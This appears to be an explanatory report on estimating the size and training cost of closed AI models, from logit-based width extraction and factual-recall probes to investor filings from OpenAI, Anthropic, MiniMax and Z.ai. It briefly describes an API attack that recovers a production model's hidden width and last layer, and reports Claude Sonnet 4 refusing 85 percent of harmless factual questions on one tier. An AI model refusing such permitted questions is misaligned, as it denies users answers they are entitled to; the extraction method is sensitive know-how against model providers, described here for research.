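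Two research teams published this method in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that OpenAI's small models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $20, they also recovered the whole last layer of both models, apart from ambiguities that don't affect the output. They found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo too, but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that width at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 of queries. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the method harder to use, so analysts can't count on it working on newer models.

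Width alone doesn't give the size. For a standard design without experts:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives an estimate of 174 billion parameters, close to the true 175 billion. But the attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, or whether the model uses experts, which can greatly change the parameter count. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two open models from the French company Mistral, both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but Mistral 7B has 7 billion parameters, while Mixtral has 47 billion because it uses experts, with about 13 billion active.

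*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the same kind of data can also reveal a narrow point one layer below the last, but this is far from enough to count all the model's layers.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

A model's size also limits how many facts it can memorize. A model can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it, and earlier research suggests that models store roughly two to four bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a test with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, 89 of which the revised version drops as ambiguous or wrong. Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line:

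accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameter count adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its measured accuracy, so an error of one percentage point in accuracy changes the estimate by about 16 percent.

To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The predictions were within a factor of two of the true size for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. The 90 percent interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimate.

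Algorithmic progress is the largest source of bias in benchmark imputation, but it biases estimates based on factual recall much less. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two percentage points a month as training methods improved, while factual recall hardly changed between 2023 and 2026.

The results for closed models are mixed. GPT-4o answered 65.4 percent of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters on Li's line, with an interval from 120 billion to 1.25 trillion. This is twice Erdil's estimate but compatible with it. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, a third of the leaked total. By this measure GPT-4 was 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, not eight times. If Li's method and Erdil's were each off by a little over a factor of two, in opposite directions, that would explain the difference.

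xAI's Grok models allow a better check, because the company's chief executive has stated their size. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk gave Grok 5 six trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Li's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are 2.1 trillion and 2.0 trillion, about a third too low but well within the interval.

Refusals cause much larger errors, because Li scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. The estimates for models that refuse often are therefore lower bounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Sonnet 4, only 51.1 percent, which would imply that Sonnet 4 is less than a twentieth the size. But on one of the harder tiers, Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting a model reason before it answers can change the estimate almost as much.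 It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. Li's first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that Li's code did not match the paper. Wrong answers were supposed to cost points, but the code never let a model's score on a tier fall below zero. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and made the line too flat, which in turn exaggerated the size of the strongest models. Sturgeon and Chan removed this floor and 131 faulty questions:

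| Model | True parameters | Li's first version | Sturgeon and Chan's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The corrected interval for GPT-5.5 is 256 billion to 8.3 trillion parameters, and Sturgeon and Chan don't trust their own central figure either. In reply, Li tried other combinations of scoring rules and comparison models, got estimates from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with an interval of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Even that interval may be too narrow,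 because the largest open model in the comparison has 1.6 trillion parameters and any estimate above that is an extrapolation.

How well a model recalls facts tracks its total parameters more closely than its active ones, because facts are spread across all the experts. Training compute, however, is calculated from active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, an analyst who used even a perfect estimate of total parameters would overestimate training compute 18-fold.

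This may explain why some estimates based on recall differ from those based on price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $25 for Opus 4.5, but Li's estimates of their total parameters are nearly the same, about 850 billion and 890 billion. Anthropic could have reduced the active parameters while keeping the total, moved to cheaper chips, or accepted a lower margin.

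### The missing number of training tokens

Suppose an analyst somehow knows that a model has exactly 200 billion active parameters. The developer could have trained it on 4 trillion tokens, following the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, or on ten times as many:

6 × 200 billion × 4 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On H100s at 40 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost between $7 million and $67 million. The model would have the same number of parameters and run at the same speed at both ends of that range. If the parameter count is also uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, the range widens from tenfold to fortyfold. With the interval from Li's recall test, the range is about a hundredfold.

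Gaps this large occur in practice. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion, so the newer model took more than seven times as much compute at the same size. Erdil explains that a company expecting many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. A cheap, popular model was therefore probably trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and an estimate that assumes 20 would be too low. But an analyst can't tell from the model's popularity whether the true ratio is 50 or 500.

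A model's size also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning followed pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI focused on this later stage for GPT-5, so the final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

### Compute spent on other models

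A new release may reuse an older model's pre-training, in which case an estimate that assumes a full training run counts the same compute twice. Li looked for reuse by comparing wrong answers, since two separately trained models rarely give the same false answer about an obscure fact. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update to Opus 4. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer to fewer than 10 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that OpenAI did a new training run. This evidence is weak because there were so few questions to compare.

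Distillation creates the opposite problem, because the student model's size doesn't reflect the cost of training its larger teacher. If the model with 200 billion active parameters learned from a teacher with 2 trillion, which the developer had trained on 20 trillion tokens, the teacher's training would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same prices, that would have cost about $340 million, compared with as little as $7 million for the student. Having the teacher write a trillion tokens of training text would take another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as the low estimate for the student's own training.

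How much of the teacher's cost to count toward the student is partly an accounting choice. Charging the whole $340 million to one student makes little sense if the developer also sells the teacher or uses it to train five other models, but leaving the sum out would be misleading if the developer built the teacher only to train that student.

Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been distilled from larger models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, without releasing it. Bloomberg and The Information reported that its performance was disappointing, while SemiAnalysis said Anthropic wanted to use it to improve smaller models. Dario Amodei later said no larger model was involved in training Sonnet, and his statement is stronger evidence than Erdil's guess. It is still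 unclear whether GPT-4o was distilled, and its price and speed would look the same either way.

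## What do investor documents reveal about the cost of one model?

Investor documents sometimes reveal how much a developer spent or planned to spend in total. An analyst can divide that total among the company's activities and models to get a *top-down estimate* of one model's cost, which in principle needs no technical details.

Companies are accountable for these documents to very different degrees. A pitch deck, the set of slides a startup shows to possible investors, consists largely of plans, and investors know that plans change. Private accounts cover money already spent or nearly so, and deceiving investors with them can be fraud, but outsiders usually see them only through a journalist's summary. A public filing goes to a regulator and the public, and carries the most legal risk. The documents become more reliable in that order, but not more detailed about individual models.

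### Anthropic's $1 billion pitch

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a deck that Anthropic was using to raise money. Anthropic planned a model called Claude-Next, which it expected to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. The plan called for spending $1 billion over the next 18 months, so the figure is a budget for that whole period rather than the cost of one training run.

Anthropic also expected the model to need on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, which allows a check. On A100s at 35 percent utilization:

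10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 25 million chip-hours

At $1 per chip-hour the run would cost $25 million, and at $4 it would cost $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion budget. "On the order of" could mean three times as much compute, but that would still cost only $76 million at $1 per chip-hour. Most of the budget must have been meant for other things, such as experiments, staff, serving customers and computing capacity that Anthropic would keep after the run.

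Later writers lost this distinction. One argument about GPT-4's cost gives the $1 billion as the cost of *training* the next version of Claude, which is at least several times the planned cost of the run. The deck is also weak evidence for the budget, because Anthropic was using it to raise money and had a reason to show a large need.

### The argument that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars

Leaked accounts are better evidence, although the best-known early example was still partly a forecast. Fortune reported that OpenAI expected to spend $416.45 million on computing and data in 2022, along with $89.31 million on staff and $38.75 million on other operations. Computing, data and staff add up to about $506 million.

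These figures are the core of a top-down argument that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars, of which roughly 80 percent was hardware, 18 percent staff and 2 percent power. The argument counts the full purchase price of the hardware, plus the company's operating expenses while it builds the model. It runs as follows:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and spent more than $400 million on computing and data that year.
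2. Anthropic expected to pay $1 billion for a model that needed about as much compute as GPT-4.
3. OpenAI raised $10 billion in 2023, after raising $1 billion in 2019, and its rival Inflection raised about $1.5 billion and probably spent much of it on a supercomputer.
4. Nvidia's data center revenue rose within three years from under $1 billion a quarter to more than $3.5 billion, enough for a few developers to have bought billion-dollar clusters.
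5. A separate calculation puts the hardware needed to train GPT-4 at about $500 million.

The dates in the first step are consistent with Altman's statement that OpenAI waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Training therefore ended around September 2022, and a run of 90 to 100 days would have started around June.

The year's spending may not all have been for GPT-4, because OpenAI also released the image generator DALL-E 2 and the speech recognizer Whisper in 2022 and served paying users of GPT-3. ChatGPT added little, since it opened only on 30 November. The leaked hardware figures imply that the final run took 43 million to 60 million chip-hours. The run would have cost 10 to 14 percent of the $416 million at $1 per chip-hour, or 21 to 29 percent at $2. Much of the rest may have gone to GPT-4's experiments and failed runs, but we can't tell how much from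 three company-wide totals.

The second step relies on the misread pitch deck. The fundraising in the third step mostly concerns future spending, since investors put in the $10 billion after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, and Inflection could use a supercomputer for many models. Nvidia's revenue came from all its customers. These facts make it plausible that a developer could afford $500 million, but they are not evidence that OpenAI spent that much on one model.

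The fifth step looks like independent confirmation. With 25,000 A100s at about $15,000 each, and chips making up 70 percent of a cluster's cost:

25,000 × $15,000 ÷ 0.70 = $536 million

This is close to $506 million, but only by coincidence, because the two sums measure different things. OpenAI got its computers from Microsoft, so the $416 million would mostly be a year's rent on computers for everything the company did. The $536 million is the price of buying one cluster that lasts for years.

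Cheap rental prices usually require a commitment of several years, which covers most of a chip's useful life, so a company that signs such a contract has in effect bought the hardware on credit. That is a good reason to count the full price of the hardware when estimating how much money a newcomer would have to raise, but not when estimating the cost of GPT-4, because the chips were later used for other work.

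The leaked total is more useful as an upper bound. If the projections were right, OpenAI spent at most $545 million on GPT-4 in 2022, since that figure also covers other operating expenses. Any earlier work on the model would add to the cost. Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million gives a lower bound. The estimate of $140 million to $190 million for the full development cost, based on Cottier and colleagues' figures, falls between the two.

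### How OpenAI divided its computing bill in 2024

To estimate more than an upper limit, an analyst needs to know what share of spending went to final training runs. Epoch AI worked out this share for OpenAI in 2024, using documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and that The Information and The New York Times reported on. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on *inference* (running finished models for users) and $1 billion on research compute amortized over "multiple years".

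The last item is amortized, meaning the expense is spread over several years of accounts, so $1 billion would be only one year's portion of what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so the analysis combines them as $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

Next comes the cost of the final runs. R&D spending precedes a release by some months, so Epoch AI counted models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it used these ranges:

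| Quantity | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size, in H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

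The run would have cost $130 million if all three values were at their low ends, and $1.2 billion if all three were at their high ends. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is an 80 percent chance that the true cost is between about $200 million and $750 million.

The other models matter less. The analysis gives GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million on H100s at $2 per hour and 40 percent utilization. Its estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is highly uncertain, spanning a hundredfold range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. For the o-series reasoning models, it assumes that the extra training took 1 to 30 percent of the compute used to train their base models.

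All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion in R&D compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four-fifths of that $480 million, so the percentage mostly reflects training on one cluster in Arizona. It also depends on the amortization guess. Without any doubling, R&D compute would be $4 billion and the final runs' share would be 12 percent. With a three-year amortization schedule, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share 8 percent.

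The spending totals are less doubtful than the way they are divided. They include projections for the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and made large losses, so it must have spent well over $4 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a profit margin of about 50 percent on serving users, which is plausible. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

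This division shows a limit of top-down estimates. The 9.6 percent came from a bottom-up estimate of GPT-4.5 and related models, built from chip counts, days and prices, not from OpenAI's accounts. An analyst who multiplies OpenAI's R&D spending by 9.6 percent to find the cost of GPT-4.5 therefore only recovers the original estimate. The percentage can add information only when applied to another year or company, and then the analyst has to assume that spending is divided in a similar way.

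### What the Hong Kong prospectuses add

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have provided a partial test of that assumption. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish a prospectus, a detailed description of the business for investors. Both prospectuses list R&D compute as a separate expense. The companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders have better evidence for estimating the compute of their final runs than they have for OpenAI's.

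Denain and Wu (2026) combined the two in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a pre-training utilization of 15 to 35 percent. This utilization is lower than usual because the H800s they assume the companies used exchange data more slowly than H100s. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Each time, they applied the same price and utilization to every model, reasoning that market conditions affect all of a company's runs alike. Independent draws for each model would have let many of the errors cancel, making the range of results too narrow.

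Final runs came to 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The inference figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which also covers Anthropic:

| Company | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of compute | Final runs' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | no estimate |
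| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

Three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, spent far more on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models than on the training runs that produced their products. This overall pattern seems reliable, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

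MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the R&D that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its figure for R&D compute includes fees paid to outside suppliers but not the cost of using its own machines.

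Denain and Wu's yearly totals for R&D compute may also be too low, which would make both shares too high. They give MiniMax's total as $141 million for the four quarters up to September 2025, but in the table above the last three of those quarters already come to $142 million. For Z.ai they give $216 million for the year to June 2025, which would mean only $33 million in the first half of that year and $183 million in the second. The article also gives two ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The middle values differ about threefold, and so would the estimated cost of that stage.

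The share may vary between developers because leaders have to find out what works, while followers can read about it, copy it or train on a leader's outputs, and so should need fewer experiments for each final run. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits this pattern, and that Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle whether the pattern holds, but OpenAI's percentage is the more natural one to use for another leading American developer.

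### What Anthropic and SpaceX had to disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $9.863 billion, more than in the entire first half.

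Investor documents are the best kind of evidence available for the total, with some reservations. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy. The third-quarter results, which Anthropic added in an amendment, are unaudited, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes. But a serious misstatement would be expensive, because people who bought the shares would have grounds to sue. By mid-November Anthropic was offering about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $62.5 billion in all.

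The figure is much less helpful for estimating the cost of a model, because "Compute and infrastructure" combines training, research and serving customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, cautions that gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) can't be calculated from this line because it includes other spending. Neither Sacra nor the press accounts of the filing separate training from serving or give a cost for any single Claude model. The American filing is less informative on these points than the prospectuses of two far smaller companies in Hong Kong.

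Other figures in the filing are easy to misuse. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial contracts as the company's own value rose, so the net loss does not show the cost of developing AI. The operating loss was only $693 million. Reported staff costs also fell without Anthropic becoming cheaper to staff in practice. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that they fell from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion in the third quarter because some stock options had fully vested.

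The filing allows a check on an earlier leak. The 2025 figures for Anthropic in the table come from reporting by The Information, based on projections the company made that December, and they add up to $6.8 billion of compute. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That falls between the amounts the filing implies for the quarter before (about $2.0 billion) and the quarter after (about $3.3 billion), so the leaked total fits well. The split of that total is less certain, because the $2.7 billion for inference follows from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

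A supplier's filing can also reveal what a customer pays. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's S-1 disclosed the price, $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic was already paying the full rate, three months would equal 38 percent of its third-quarter bill. The contract does not specify which models the chips train.

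An earlier draft of SpaceX's filing also stated that the first two clusters at its Colossus II site cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, but SpaceX deleted the figure before publication. The figure almost certainly excludes the chips, which would make it unsuitable for pricing the hardware behind xAI's Grok models. A megawatt supplies roughly 700 H100s with their cooling and networking, and at $20,000 each the chips alone would cost $14 million. If the figure does exclude them, Morningstar's calculation that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month applies only to the buildings and power supply.

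### Dividing Anthropic's total

The top-down calculation itself has only three terms:

cost of final runs = company compute spending × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D

Both shares are unknown for Anthropic in 2026. If R&D took 30 percent of the $8.945 billion and final runs took 5 percent of R&D, the final runs cost $134 million. If the shares were 70 percent and 30 percent, the runs cost $1.9 billion. Even with an exact company total, guessing the shares leaves a fourteenfold range.

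The revenue figure narrows the first one. Whatever Anthropic didn't spend on serving customers is available for R&D:

R&D compute = total compute − revenue × (1 − gross margin)

Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. At 2025's reported margin of 40 percent, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the whole compute bill, so the margin must have risen a good deal unless much of the cost of serving customers falls outside that bill. A 60 percent margin would leave $2.4 billion for R&D, or 27 percent of compute, and an 80 percent margin would leave $5.7 billion, or 64 percent. Keeping the R&D share at its 2025 level of 60 percent would require a margin of 78 percent. If Anthropic leaves free users out of its gross margin, this calculation counts the cost of serving them as R&D, so the true R&D share could be somewhat lower.

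For the second share, an analyst can borrow the percentages for OpenAI and MiniMax:

| R&D share of compute | Final runs' share of R&D | All final runs, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (guess) | 5% (guess) | $134 million |
| 27% (60% margin) | 9.6% (as at OpenAI) | $233 million |
| 60% (as in 2025) | 9.6% (as at OpenAI) | $515 million |
| 64% (80% margin) | 22.6% (as at MiniMax) | $1.3 billion |
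| 70% (guess) | 30% (guess) | $1.9 billion |

Using sourced shares narrows the range from fourteenfold to between fivefold and sixfold. If Anthropic resembles OpenAI more than MiniMax, the total is about $230 million to $550 million. This narrower range is only as reliable as that comparison, and OpenAI's share comes from a year in which it trained one unusually large model.

These sums also cover every final run that Anthropic paid for in those six months, so the analyst has to divide them again to estimate the cost of a single model. If the largest model accounted for four-fifths of the money, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI, it would have cost $190 million to $440 million. If Anthropic trained three models of equal size, each would have cost $80 million to $180 million. Investor documents don't show how the spending was divided among models, so an analyst has to rely on release dates, prices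 and guesses about size.

The same method can be tried on GPT-4. ChatGPT had only just launched by the end of 2022, so nearly all of the $416 million could have gone to R&D, and 9.6 percent of that is $40 million. At $1 each, the leaked chip-hours would cost $43 million to $60 million. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but at $2 per chip-hour the second would be two to three times the first.

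### Matching the money to the right months

Spending at these companies grows so fast that the choice of period matters as much as either share. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, You (2026) found that Anthropic's annual compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Spending that grows fourfold a year rises by 41 percent every quarter and doubles every six months.

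Suppose Anthropic trained a model in the second quarter of 2026 and released it in the third. An estimate of the model's cost should start from the second quarter's total of $5.6 billion, which *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes from the S-1. Starting from the third quarter's $9.9 billion would overestimate the cost by 76 percent.

The studies of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all assume a lag of about one quarter between spending and release. This convention is reasonable, but it can't be right for every model. By Epoch AI's own dates, GPT-4.5's training run ended around September 2024, about five months before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Long runs also span reporting periods, which splits their cost between one set of accounts and the next.

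Commitments cause larger errors than lags do because they are promises to spend over many years. Forlini reports that Anthropic had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, under contracts lasting up to 20 years. A week later, the amended filing put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reports a leaked projection that OpenAI would spend about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 alone at about $50 billion. Only the last figure covers a short enough period to help estimate the cost of current models, and it still combines training with serving.

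### Discounts, credits and circular payments

Even the right total for the right months doesn't show how much computing the money bought, because prices differ between contracts. Anthropic's bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, of which $5.0 billion went on short-term capacity. The company says this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. According to Dina, Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. If the short-term price were one and a half times the long-term price, the $5.0 billion would have bought only as much computing as $3.3 billion under long-term contracts.

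The hourly price assigned to a training run could considerably change the reported cost of a single model. A run of 100 million chip-hours costs $200 million at $2 per hour and $300 million at $3. The company may be using capacity at both prices on the same day, and its accountants decide internally which price to assign to each run. Bottom-up estimates avoid this problem by assuming one market price for every developer, but that price may differ from what the developer actually paid.

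Suppliers that are also investors make the price even harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to computing capacity from Amazon, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Some of Amazon's investment can therefore return to Amazon as payment for computing. Forlini notes that Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and sold it compute, while buying its products. The expense in Anthropic's accounts is real, since it gave up shares to obtain the money. But the invoice price is only one part of the deal, and the two sides could have traded a higher price for better terms on the shares, or the reverse.

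Cloud credits can make a developer's recorded spending higher than the market value of its compute. Suppose a cloud company pays for $1 billion of a developer's shares with credits, which the developer can spend only on that company's chips at a list price of $4 per chip-hour. The credits buy 250 million chip-hours. If other customers rent the same chips for $2 per hour, those chip-hours are worth $500 million, although the accounts may show an expense of $1 billion. A top-down estimate based on the accounts would be twice as high as a bottom-up estimate of the same run based on the $2 price, even if neither contained an error. To reconcile them, an analyst would need the contract price per chip-hour, which companies rarely publish.

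## How are gaps filled and separate pieces of evidence combined?

For most models with undisclosed training figures, no single method supplies every number needed to estimate the cost. An analyst may know the chip but not the running time, or the compute but not the price. The analyst fills each gap with a default value, then checks the result against any other available evidence.

### Default values for missing facts

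Epoch AI explains how it fills gaps in its database of models. Cottier and colleagues, whose cost study draws on that database, add defaults for dates and prices:

| Missing fact | Default | Reason | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | The chip the developer would normally have used that year | Google, for instance, trains on its own chips, called TPUs | Epoch AI |
| Number format | 32-bit before 2019, usually 16-bit for later large models | Common practice in each period | Epoch AI |
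| Utilization | 30–50% | Typical of large runs | Epoch AI |
| Training time | About 33 days | Median of the models with known times | Cottier and colleagues |
| Start of training | Publication date, minus the training time and 60 more days | The developer has to evaluate the model and write the paper | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cloud provider | Google Cloud for Google's labs, Microsoft Azure for OpenAI | Ownership and partnerships | Cottier and colleagues |
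| Rental price | The rate for a three-year commitment | Large customers pay less than the list price | Cottier and colleagues |

The default training time of 33 days looks the least realistic, since GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100. It has little effect on Cottier and colleagues' estimates, because they can usually calculate chip-hours from the training compute. They need the training time mainly to work out when training began, and so how much value the chips had already lost. If a run took 100 days instead of 33, it began 67 days earlier, when the chips were worth about 6 percent more. But an analyst who knew only the number of chips and multiplied it by 33 days would get a third of that run's true cost.

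Assumptions about when the chips arrived and when training began also have little effect on the cost estimates. When Cottier and colleagues changed these assumptions, the average estimated cost fell by 4 percent in one test and rose by 10 percent in another.

Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for a few quotes and found that customers could negotiate prices well below the public ones. They concluded that the public three-year rate was closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter rental. When they had no price for the right chip, provider and date, they used the price from the nearest date or for a similar chip.

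These defaults all describe typical models, but people most want cost estimates for unusually large models from unusually secretive companies. A default that is right on average across a database can therefore be badly wrong for one of these models.

### From the final run to all development compute

Cottier and colleagues based their multiplier of 1.2 to 4, with its median of 2.2, on four pieces of evidence:

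- **GPT-3:** OpenAI trained smaller versions of the model with 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14 percent of the main run. This gives a multiplier of at least 1.14, and the true one is almost certainly higher because the figure leaves out failures and other experiments.
- **OPT-175B:** Meta's developers put the total cost of this imitation of GPT-3 at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run.
- **BLOOM:** The developers of this open model used about 63 percent of their compute on smaller versions, which implies a multiplier of about 2.7.
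- **Meta's AI machines:** One published estimate found one unit of experimentation for every two of training, or a multiplier of 1.5. But "training" there included retraining and the search for good settings, so the multiplier for final runs alone would be higher.

None of the four cases reaches 4, the upper end of the range. Cottier and colleagues chose that value because a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

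More recent company accounts suggest that even 4 may be too low for leading developers. The estimated shares of research and development compute that went to final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax correspond to multipliers of about 10, 8 and 4.4. These multipliers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a company's research budget also pays for future models and models it never releases. If a final run cost $100 million, a multiplier of 2.2 gives $220 million for all development compute, while OpenAI's gives about $1 billion.

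Estimating staff costs also requires assumptions about how much time people spent on a model. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed in each model's paper and generally assumed that each spent between 5 and 80 percent of full time on the project. The GPT-4 report lists 284 contributors and the report on Google's Gemini models lists 941. Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of the Gemini contributors spent only about 1 percent of full time each, but staff still made up 49 percent of Gemini Ultra's estimated development cost, the highest share among the four models studied. They warn that this share may be too high, since Google may have credited more people.

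### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and disclosed just enough to make an estimate possible. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, names the chip, TPUv4. Google trained the model across several data centers, with the chips grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. The report doesn't give the number of SuperPods, how long training took, or Ultra's parameter and token counts.

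In its report, the Gemini Team gives a "goodput" of 97 percent for its largest training job, meaning the job spent 97 percent of elapsed time on useful new steps instead of recovering from failures. Goodput is easy to confuse with utilization, which measures how fast the chips work during those steps. An analyst who entered 97 percent as the utilization would roughly double the compute estimate.

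The report also discloses that the team chose the number of tokens for its largest models by the published method behind the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. If Ultra followed that ratio and used all its parameters for every token, its compute would be:

6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

A reliable leak of the parameter count would then have been enough to estimate the compute. Epoch AI had no such leak, so it had to start from the hardware.

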